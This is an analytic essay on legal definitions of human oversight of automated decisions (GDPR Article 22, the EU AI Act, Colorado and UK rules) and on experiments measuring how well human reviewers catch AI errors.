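Institutional review still requires someone to decide what counts as adequate oversight. Green would require agencies to show that staff can perform "the desired oversight functions" and that the algorithm improves human decisions. Green says the meaning of "improves" depends on context and mentions accuracy and fairness as common standards, so the council still has to settle on a definition when it votes.

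Councillors who saw the trained caseworker's results could disagree about them, just as Novak and Reyes might, depending on how they weigh a wrongful stop against a missed fraud. Some may also ask whether claimants get a hearing, which error counts don't show. The council could use a checklist based on the work of the legal scholar Melanie Fink. According to Universiteit Leiden (2026), Fink groups the AI Act's requirements for effective oversight under the overseer's authority, comprehension and environment. The checklist would help councillors notice that the caseworker has too little time, but they would still have to decide how many wrongful stops to accept.

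The advantage of Green's scheme is that elected officials would have to settle this publicly before anyone lost money, whereas Article 14's open-ended wording might leave it to a court years later.

### What claimants could lose

Unlike Green, Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* for removing human oversight from some decisions. Himmelreich's reason is that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow an AI system's advice less in the cases where it would help most. Decision-makers who know this about themselves should therefore commit in advance to defer to the system. This makes sense only if the system decides better than they do, which somebody has to establish first and keep checking.

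Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of people who did not answer its questionnaires. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of the fraud findings made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole difference. Still, the figures suggest that even poor review can protect many people. They also support Green's argument, since no agency should use a system whose fraud findings are wrong 44% of the time even after review.

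The benefits office would do similar harm if it dismissed its trained caseworker and changed nothing else. The 12 wrong flags she rejects each day would become stopped payments, adding up to 2,640 a year over 220 working days. If the office first corrected the software so that it produced 15 fewer wrong flags a day, claimants would be better off even without her. It therefore matters a great deal whether the improvements come before or after the human leaves.

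In the EU, dismissing her would also bring the decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, so claimants would gain the safeguards for solely automated decisions. But a right to human intervention usually helps only after the payment has stopped, and only if the claimant asks. Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask.

A council that reviews the system once a year cannot help a claimant whose payment stops on Friday because of an old address. Lawmakers could therefore add Green's review to the existing duty instead of replacing it. They could let an office drop case-by-case review once it had shown, using files with known answers, that claimants fared at least as well without it. The office would still need to employ someone claimants could reach, with the power to restore a payment the same day.

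## Whether loose wording lets organisations avoid the rules

Critics of "human in the loop" suspect that organisations profit from its vagueness, and the charge of humanwashing rests partly on that suspicion. An organisation could take advantage of loose wording in four ways:

- add a nominal human so that a law no longer applies;
- meet a duty of oversight by creating a role with no real work in it;
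- blame the reviewer when something goes wrong;
- describe the same arrangement differently to each regulator, using whichever sense of a term suits.

Evidence that organisations use loose wording to avoid the rules varies in strength. Sometimes it shows only that the wording would let an organisation escape, not that any has. Sometimes it shows non-compliance, but not the reason for it. Intent is the hardest to establish. If the benefits office allows its caseworker 90 seconds for each flag, it may have a tight budget, or a lawyer may have told the manager that a click is enough to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. The records of the caseworker's work would look the same either way, so an investigator would need the manager's emails to find out which it was.

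### Credit scores and a symbolic review

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to pay their debts. After a bank refused someone a loan, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

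On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan if the score is too low. One reason for the ruling was that if only the refusal counted as a decision, nobody could give the applicant a proper explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have to explain it. Another was that this narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22.

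The judges described how dividing the work could let SCHUFA and the banks escape the GDPR, but did not find that they had divided it for that purpose. SCHUFA has sold credit information since 1927, long before the GDPR. But the phrase "draws strongly" is also vague. SCHUFA said after the ruling that most of its clients consider the scores important but not usually decisive on their own. A bank could try to keep the score outside Article 22 by having a loan officer glance at a payslip as well, and the applicant could not see how much the payslip had mattered.

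The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled more directly on nominal human review on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said specialists in its risk team examined such cases and two had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal judges did not. The drivers had received standard messages, nobody at Uber had discussed the accusations with them in person, and Uber had not explained how well qualified the reviewers were. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act", so the drivers kept their rights under Article 22.

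Because Uber could not prove its account, the judges found that it had not complied with the GDPR. They did not find that it had set up the team to evade the law, and a company might well want people to check accusations of fraud for its own reasons. The case also suggests that counting reviewers is a poor safeguard, because a second reviewer who follows the software adds very little to the first.

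### Employers who judge their own coverage

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives a candidate's score and interview equal weight therefore does not have to audit the tool, and nobody outside the company can see the weights.

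For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker would, for the audits and notices that the law requires. The students found audits from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These counts do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer may have published nothing because it used no such tool, because it decided its recruiters kept enough discretion to put the tool outside the law, or because it ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since an outsider cannot tell these reasons apart. The study is good evidence that the wording gives employers an opportunity to avoid the rules, but it cannot establish how many took it.

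Better evidence of non-compliance came in December 2025, when the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one violation. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, but rejected candidates rarely know that software scored them. The auditors did not investigate why companies had fallen short, and an employer that expects no inspection has little need to exploit the wording of "substantially assist".

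### A duty met in 1.2 seconds

The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet, so no company can yet have met them with an empty role. American health insurers have long had a comparable duty in many states, where a doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that software at the insurer Cigna picked out claims in which the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and that Cigna's doctors then signed the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 7,500 hours at the benefits caseworker's 90 seconds a file.

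Cigna replied that this was simple sorting software for routine claims, and that nobody went without care, since the patients had already been treated. But ProPublica also described internal documents in which Cigna estimated how much it would save by adding a test to the list, and assumed that about 5% of patients would appeal. This is closer to evidence of intent than anything in the SCHUFA or Uber rulings, because Cigna had planned for rejections on that scale. Still, an insurer that wants to save money does not necessarily want to evade a review law. Its managers may have believed that a doctor's signature was a review, and a law that left "review" undefined would have made that easier to believe.

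### The person who signs

Elish's account of operators who absorb the blame for a system's failure fits what happened after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018. Federal investigators named the safety driver's distraction by a phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. County prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

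The Uber case is evidence that the law can punish the human overseer without punishing the company that designed the role. Prosecutors were applying ordinary criminal law, so the outcome did not depend on any vague term for oversight. The outcome is also not evidence that Uber hired safety drivers to take the blame.

Vague terms could matter more in civil claims, where a court must decide whose carelessness caused a loss. Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) summarises Marnie Silva Urdaneta's paper on this question, which compares Spanish and French law. Silva Urdaneta argues that the person who signs a decision may not be the one who controlled it. Effective control requires relevant information, an understanding of how the system works, a real chance to contradict it, and the power to intervene.

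However, showing that the benefits caseworker lacked control would not automatically make the office or the software firm liable. On Silva Urdaneta's account, a claimant must still prove that poor oversight caused the loss, and the court must identify who controlled the conditions that mattered. The claimant could therefore lose against everyone, which would leave them worse off than if the court had unfairly held the caseworker liable. Silva Urdaneta argues about what courts should do, so the paper doesn't establish how often organisations shift blame in this way.

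### Different accounts of one arrangement

No court or regulator seems to have caught an organisation telling two authorities incompatible things about the same human reviewer. The closest documented case concerns what Tesla told one regulator and what it told buyers. California requires carmakers to have a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads, but not for driver assistance that a person supervises. In letters to the state's motor vehicle department in 2020, a Tesla lawyer wrote that neither Autopilot nor "Full Self-Driving" made the company's cars autonomous, while Tesla was selling the features under those names. In 2025 an administrative judge agreed with the department that the names had misled buyers.

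Tesla chose both descriptions deliberately, which is evidence that it meant to stress human supervision to one audience and automation to another. But the judge ruled on advertising and did not find that Tesla had unlawfully avoided the permit rules. The letters may even have been the more accurate description.

A company can also honestly give regulators different answers, because their laws differ. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares rules on automated decisions that take effect in California and Colorado on 1 January 2027. California's rules do not apply if a reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law applies if the output has more than a minimal effect on the decision, even if a person makes the decision. A company that hires in both states could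 truthfully tell California that its recruiters decide and tell Colorado that the software influences them.

The problem arises when the company gives different regulators conflicting facts. If it told California that recruiters read every application and told Colorado that they rarely look beyond the score, one of the statements would be false. Regulators could detect this by asking the company to describe the work itself, such as how long recruiters spend on each application and what they can see, and then comparing its answers.

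### A richer definition in the UK

The UK has tried to tighten the word "solely" by adding "meaningful" to the statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

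The new test plainly excludes a caseworker who approves flags unread. It is less clear about one who spends 90 seconds on each flag and rejects 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The reference to profiling helps somewhat, because a risk score is a profile, and the more she relies on it, the weaker the office's case becomes. But the Act sets no minimum review time, standard of competence or required rate of catching errors.

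Parliament also changed what an organisation gains by passing the test. The new articles keep the old restriction on solely automated decisions mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For most other data, a company may automate the decision as long as it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A British lender therefore has less reason to add a nominal human to avoid the restriction, but partly because the restriction itself is now weaker.

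In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view of their own. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that they need the practical power to act on that view in the time they have.

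Under Article 22A, a reviewer's mere presence is already not enough, so the committee's useful addition is its account of what a reviewer needs. In the benefits office, that account would count against showing the caseworker the risk score before she has read the file. The committee's recommendations are not law, but a regulator could draw on them, and the government could make some of them binding under Article 22D.

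### Making the human irrelevant to scope in the EU

The European Commission has taken a different approach to deciding which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose, so a tool for ranking job applicants is high-risk even if a person reviews the ranking. Data Protection Report (2026), a law firm's blog, summarises this as no human-in-the-loop exemption.

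There is a narrower exemption, however. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider treat a system on the high-risk list as not high-risk if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
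- prepares for an assessment.

None of these is available if the system profiles people. The provider must also document its reasons and register the system.

The Commission accepts that the human's role can help to prove that a task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider cannot avoid the rules "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement. Data Protection Report gives an example from the draft. Software that writes a job advertisement from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already listed may be doing a narrow procedural task, but software that works out the necessary qualifications itself is not. A recruiter could approve the final text in either case, but in the second the software has chosen the qualifications, and that choice affects candidates.

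The draft also covers attempts to avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts, which involve no human. A provider might split benefits software into one part that extracts facts from a file, another that calculates a score and a third that sorts the queue, and claim that each part is merely preparatory. The Commission would assess the combined system if its parts together influence the decision. Parts that are genuinely separable and do not materially affect the decision could still be exempt.

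Under the Commission's approach, adding a nominal human no longer takes a system out of the high-risk class, which closes the first of the four routes. The second is still open, because the benefits office could still try to meet Article 14 by giving someone an oversight role in name only.

The approach also leaves the GDPR unchanged. A legislator could not simply apply the Commission's solution to it, because an exemption like the one in Article 22 has to depend on what the human did.

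The May text is not final. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Even the final version will not bind anyone. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledges, in the part on general principles, that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Authorities will probably start from the guidelines anyway, so a company that ignored them would need a good argument.

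### Making the employer prove it in Colorado

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers software that "materially influences" decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and public benefits. The software's output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect its outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. An employer could use this wording to avoid the law, much as others have used "solely", by saying that the recruiter made the decision and barely considered the score.

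The state's attorney general, who had to write detailed rules, responded with a presumption. If certain facts hold, the law treats the score as having influenced the decision unless the employer proves otherwise. The Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions in August. Both applied the presumption if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision was consistent with it. They differed in what would rebut it:

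| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A minimal factor is one that | has only a trifling, trivial or incidental impact. | is not a substantial factor. |
| If other factors mattered more | the score may still count. | the score may be minimal if they mattered significantly more. |
| Typical evidence for a rebuttal | The recruiter recorded a judgement before seeing the score. | The recruiter independently reviewed other substantial information. |

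The law blog Byte Back (2026) observed that companies, as they work today, would find it easier to satisfy Standard 2 and argue that their tools fall outside the law. Standard 2 is also easier to satisfy without any independent thought, because a recruiter who reads the CV after seeing the score may only be looking for reasons to agree with it, whereas the score cannot have influenced a judgement time-stamped before the recruiter saw it.

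Business groups preferred the looser version. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) welcomed the attorney general's choice of Standard 2 in an October draft and asked for further changes. Crenshaw objected that the presumption penalised accuracy, because a trained reviewer who agreed with the software for independent reasons would trigger it. This is open lobbying, which any company is entitled to do, and it is not evidence that anyone has evaded a rule.

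Crenshaw is right that an inspector can learn little from a caseworker's agreement with the software. In the benefits office, where 270 of 300 flags are correct, a perfect caseworker would agree 270 times and one who read nothing would agree 300 times. An inspector could not tell from the result of any single case which of them had decided it. But that is also why it is reasonable to ask the employer for evidence about the review, which only the employer has. Under the presumption, people can still agree with the software, but they must keep a record of why.

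The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes wording under which the presumption of influence applies once the employer reviews a score or ranking "before or during the decision-making process". The presumption no longer depends on whether the outcome was consistent with the score or ranking. Instead, employers can cite a decision that departed from the output as evidence against influence. They can also show that the decision-maker independently reviewed other substantial information and had the necessary time, authority and expertise.

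In one example from the rules, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees an AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but evidence of the other work can probably rebut it. A manager who hires the first person on the ranked list cannot rebut it. Including time among the evidence improves on definitions that mention only authority and training. An employer whose recruiters spend 20 seconds on each candidate would struggle to show that they had the time reasonably necessary.

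If the presumption stands, the employer has not necessarily done anything wrong, but it has to tell a rejected candidate within 30 days what role the software played. The candidate can also ask for a human review of the decision, which the employer must finish within 45 days and without help from AI. The Colorado General Assembly defines this review fairly strictly. The reviewer must consider the available relevant primary evidence, be trained, have authority to override the decision, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output".

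But the statute also has loose wording. It requires the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company with thousands of rejected applicants might argue that it cannot afford a review for each. The statute also excludes activities related to technology for fraud prevention, including identity checks and "reporting controls required under state or federal law". It is unclear whether "required under state or federal law" limits the whole exclusion or only the reporting controls. If it limits only the reporting controls, the law would not cover software like the benefits office's at all, whatever the caseworker did.

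Colorado's scheme is not fully settled either. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Staney reported on 3 December that the adopted rules were not yet final. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement is on hold while a court considers a challenge by the AI company xAI, which sued in April over the state's earlier AI law. The hold lasts until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation.

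### Comparing the three repairs

Suppose a recruiter sees a match score for each applicant, spends 20 seconds on the application and nearly always follows the score. The three repairs would treat the employer's hiring software differently:

| | UK | European Commission | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines coverage? | Whether the recruiter's involvement is meaningful | What the software is for | Whether the score materially influenced the decision |
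| Is this software covered? | Probably, if someone investigates how the recruiter works | Yes | Yes, unless the employer can prove an independent review |
| How might a company still escape? | By giving the recruiter training and authority but no time | By presenting the software as preparatory, or by meeting Article 14 with an empty role | By documenting reviews that changed nothing, or by using an exclusion |
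| Status in December 2026 | In force | Non-binding draft | Law passed; rules adopted but not final; enforcement on hold |

The Commission's approach protects best against companies adding a human in name only, because they gain nothing by doing so. An inspector can usually establish what software is for from its manual and marketing, without watching anybody work. The approach suits a duty like Article 14, where the law should apply before anyone assesses the quality of the oversight. For an exemption like Article 22, lawmakers need one of the other two approaches.

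Of those two options, shifting the burden of proof better addresses the problem with New York's law. Outsiders could not tell whether an employer that published nothing had a lawful reason or was breaking the law. Under a presumption, an employer that stays silent counts as covered by the law. The Uber ruling worked similarly, in that the drivers won because Uber had not substantiated its account of the review. But those drivers had to go through two courts first, whereas Colorado's employers know in advance what they will need to show.

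A presumption still needs a definition, because somebody has to decide which evidence is enough to rebut it. Companies will produce signed forms if those are accepted. A legislator could combine the two by presuming that a score influenced the decision and accepting as a rebuttal only evidence that is hard to manufacture, such as judgements recorded before the reviewer saw the score, or the reviewer's results on files with planted errors. This evidence would cost more to produce than a signature. A small employer that hires three people a year could not produce meaningful error rates, so the recorded judgement would have to be enough.

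None of the repairs requires proof of intent, which is a considerable advantage because the evidence rarely shows it. Under Colorado's rules, an employer whose recruiters have 20 seconds for each candidate has the same difficulty complying whether it was short of staff or trying to avoid the law. The repairs do less to stop companies from blaming recruiters. A company that has to document its reviews will have a detailed record of what each recruiter did, and could use it against the recruiter after a mistake. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by requiring the record to state who set the workload.

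## Whether people can do what the definitions ask

An organisation can follow the rules in good faith, train its reviewers, give them authority, and still find that they miss most of the errors. How often that happens is an empirical question that bears on what "human oversight" should mean. Regulators like definitions by causal role partly because inspectors can easily check whether someone fills the role. But filling the role is a good sign of safety only if the people who fill it usually catch errors. Otherwise, a definition that requires only the role will approve arrangements that don't protect people.

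### A heart-sound AI that got worse

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants: 18 final-year medical students, 19 junior doctors and 11 experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers reduced the accuracy of the advice from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. In the last ten, they also showed the picture of one recording with the sound of another, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

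In the first block, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly, fewer than if they had accepted all the AI's advice. In the last block, the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, and participants got 58% right, which means they accepted 42% of its errors. Anyone who had realised this could have scored 100% by reversing the advice. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

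Half the participants had to classify each recording before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. The researchers expected this technique, called cognitive forcing, to help people resist bad advice, but it did not. This group's initial answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but after seeing the advice they got only 52% right in the last block, compared with 65% for participants who saw the advice before answering. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves rather than the system.

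The participants had the same causal role throughout, because no classification counted until they entered it. An inspector who checked only the role would have given the first and last blocks the same rating.

### Missed errors and rejected good advice

Other studies have found similar detection rates. In *EduPanel* (2026), a panel of three AI agents rated teaching videos, researchers planted errors in some of the ratings, and experts then reviewed them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the planted errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. The benefits caseworker, who rejects 40% of wrong flags after training, is therefore a fairly realistic example.

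Noticing an error is also different from acting on it. The experts usually kept their own ratings, changing 21% of them when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. These figures support the advice of Langer and colleagues to measure both whether overseers detect bad outputs and whether they override them. Keeping one's own rating can be the correct response to a bad suggestion, so the figures do not show that the experts failed.

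The problem is older than current AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians failed to overrule incorrect computer advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. People also miss errors when no machine is advising them. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), 203 peer reviewers in one trial caught about a third of the major errors, and 68% overlooked that the conclusions did not follow from the results. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors, and short training improved this only modestly. Automation bias therefore cannot explain every missed error, since some are hard to see.

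Overseers can also make the opposite error of rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. Without AI, their misdiagnosis rate for the severe condition was 20.6%. The AI correctly gave every severe case a high probability, but seeing its output improved the cardiologists' rate only slightly, though they became faster and more consistent.

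The review article *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* attributes both kinds of mistake to clinicians' tendency to accept advice that fits their first impression and dismiss advice that does not. If that is right, warning them to trust the machine less would lead them to accept less bad advice but reject more good advice.

### What three months of oversight did to eight tutors

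Faas and colleagues studied what happens when oversight becomes a routine part of someone's job, which a session with 40 recordings cannot show. For a whole semester, they followed university tutors who oversaw an AI assistant used by 159 students, through twelve weekly meetings, two workshops and four questionnaires. The study did not count the errors that the tutors caught. The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, calling it "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". They talked about the task less and less in their weekly meetings.

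Partway through, the researchers changed the interface. The tutors particularly liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, because it made the work more interesting. That may help them stay attentive, but it makes their reviews less useful for safety, because conversations chosen for interest are a poor sample for estimating how often the assistant goes wrong. The tutors also skipped most of the 2,493 interactions.

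The tutors also did not agree on what counted as an error. One of them noticed a problem in one chat and then saw the opposite as the problem in another, and the group gave the assistant contradictory feedback. Faas and colleagues conclude that better design cannot fix this, because someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. The study covered only eight tutors on one course, so it cannot show how common these problems are. But anyone who measures overseers by the errors they catch must first define what counts as an error.

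### How risk scores change judgement

Two earlier experiments tested how an algorithm's risk scores affect people's judgement. The first asked whether people can tell when to rely on the algorithm. In March 2019, Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, recruited members of the American public online. They asked 1,156 of them to predict whether criminal defendants would be arrested or miss court before trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 real cases. For each prediction, the score was

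1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect prediction scores 1, and someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.75.

| Who made the prediction | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown the algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who judged first, then saw the prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
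| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

People working without the algorithm did little or no better than someone who always answered "50%". The algorithm improved their predictions, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone. No matter how the researchers presented its predictions, participants could not judge how accurate it was, or how accurate they were themselves. They generally did not rely on it more when it was more accurate. When the algorithm's prediction was higher than participants' unaided estimate, they typically moved halfway towards it for Black defendants, but only 12% of the way for white defendants. Having participants make their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's greatly reduced this gap.

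Judging first helped in this experiment but not in the heart-sound study, probably because the two tested different things. Green and Chen's algorithm outperformed the participants throughout, and people who judged first seem to have learned from it, since even their initial predictions beat those of people working alone. Judging first may help people learn from a good system without helping them resist a broken one. Recording the first judgement still lets an inspector see when reviewers abandon correct answers.

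The second experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021), separated predictions from decisions. In it, 2,140 laypeople decided whether to detain defendants or grant government loans for home improvements. Both decisions require weighing risk against other aims, such as a defendant's liberty or help for poorer applicants. Risk scores made people's predictions more accurate, but also changed how much weight they gave to risk when deciding. In the loan task, participants became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and government aid fell by 8.3%. In the pretrial task, the racial disparity in detention rose by 1.9%.

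A benefits office could have the same problem. If the software displays only a probability of fraud, a caseworker may start to treat fraud as the only thing that matters, even though the office also wants to keep honest families housed. A test of her accuracy would not reveal this change. Green later used research of this kind to argue that oversight policies require people to do things they cannot do reliably.

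### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

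The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One set of experiments, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks, illustrates this:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
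| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. This supports Green's objection to having staff check software that an agency adopted because it predicts better than they do.

The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have been a sign of improvement. But in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents collected and analysed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison,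 because most experiments never tested the AI by itself and so cannot show whether a human reviewer improves on it.

These averages do not prove that organisations should remove their reviewers, because they mostly concern ordinary performance, while lawmakers may want overseers for the rare day when a system fails badly. A reviewer who adds a few small errors each week but prevents one disaster could be worth having. The heart-sound experiment is more relevant to such failures, and its participants prevented only part of the damage.

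### Where human review helped

Human review can reduce harm. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was wrong every time, and participants corrected 58% of its errors. The best evidence from real work is in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of staff who used a risk score to help screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline. Staff were less likely to follow scores that a technical fault had made wrong, even when overriding them required a supervisor's approval.

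The hotline staff had independent information because they had also heard the caller's account. The heart-sound participants had only the recording and a few facts about the patient. A caseworker who can phone a claimant is more like the hotline staff. A caseworker who sees only a score and a thin file has less independent information than either group.

Reviewers need time and authority, but these are not enough. Nobody can review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors supposedly did. But participants in the heart-sound study could replay each recording as often as they liked and still accepted many wrong answers. They also had the final say, and many used it to replace a correct answer with the AI's wrong one.

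Knowing a system's error rate should help people decide when to trust it, but only if the figure is current. The heart-sound participants were told that the AI was 96% accurate, but by the end it was never right. The benefits office should therefore tell its caseworkers how the software has performed this month on each type of claim, rather than give them the supplier's pre-launch figure.

Dividing the work between people and AI may help more than having people check all of it. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, though the comparison is exploratory and cannot establish cause. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a case consistent with this, in which AI agents reviewing 72 student research projects reliably caught technical, code and data problems but missed problems of interpretation and context.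 A benefits office could let software compare declared income with tax records and have caseworkers assess claimants' explanations.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) is more favourable, and argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable. Three experts rated 280 runs of AI research systems without knowing which system had produced each one. When a human investigator refused to approve a study because of a design flaw, the researchers counted this as a success. That is reasonable if the aim is to keep bad research from being published. But a benefits office that judged its caseworkers this way would also need to count the correct flags they rejected, or the caseworker who rejected the most flags would look like the best.

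### What the AI Act can require about automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*). On the narrowest reading, a provider could comply by putting a warning in the manual. The experiments give little reason to expect such a warning to help much. None tested a warning by itself, but cognitive forcing, which demands much more of people, did not protect participants in the heart-sound experiment.

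Laux and Ruschemeier reject the narrow reading. They argue that a provider must check whether its measures actually make overseers aware of automation bias, and should take measures to reduce it, because Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. They also think deployers share the duty, although the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's obligations. They base this on Article 26(2) and on the deployer's control over many causes of the bias, including workload. For example, a benefits office decides how many flags each employee reviews in a day.

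This reading is persuasive, but hard to enforce. One missed error rarely proves bias, because the reviewer may have been careless or the case difficult. An authority would need a series of decisions, and an expert could check their timestamps for signs of inattention. Timestamps would expose a doctor who approves a claim every second, but not one who listens to a recording three times and then defers to the machine. Planted errors would help in the second case, especially if the reviewer also records a judgement before seeing the machine's advice.

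The Act does not mention algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may therefore design systems that encourage people to override them too often, which could harm the people affected as well as the deployer. They recommend that the European standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that companies would have to update their methods as the evidence changes. On present evidence, the standards should not treat cognitive forcing as enough on its own.

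### What the experiments cannot show

Most of these experiments used short, isolated tasks. In the heart-sound study, the AI always got worse in the same order, and much faster than most real systems would. The last block combined useless advice with mismatched pictures, so the researchers cannot tell which mattered more. They also note that real doctors can examine the patient, which should help, but face fatigue and competing demands, which should make the task harder.

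Errors were also unusually common. Researchers planted errors in about a quarter of the ratings that the *EduPanel* experts reviewed, compared with a tenth of the flags in the benefits office. People may search less carefully when errors are even rarer, so laboratory tests could overstate how well people catch errors in practice.

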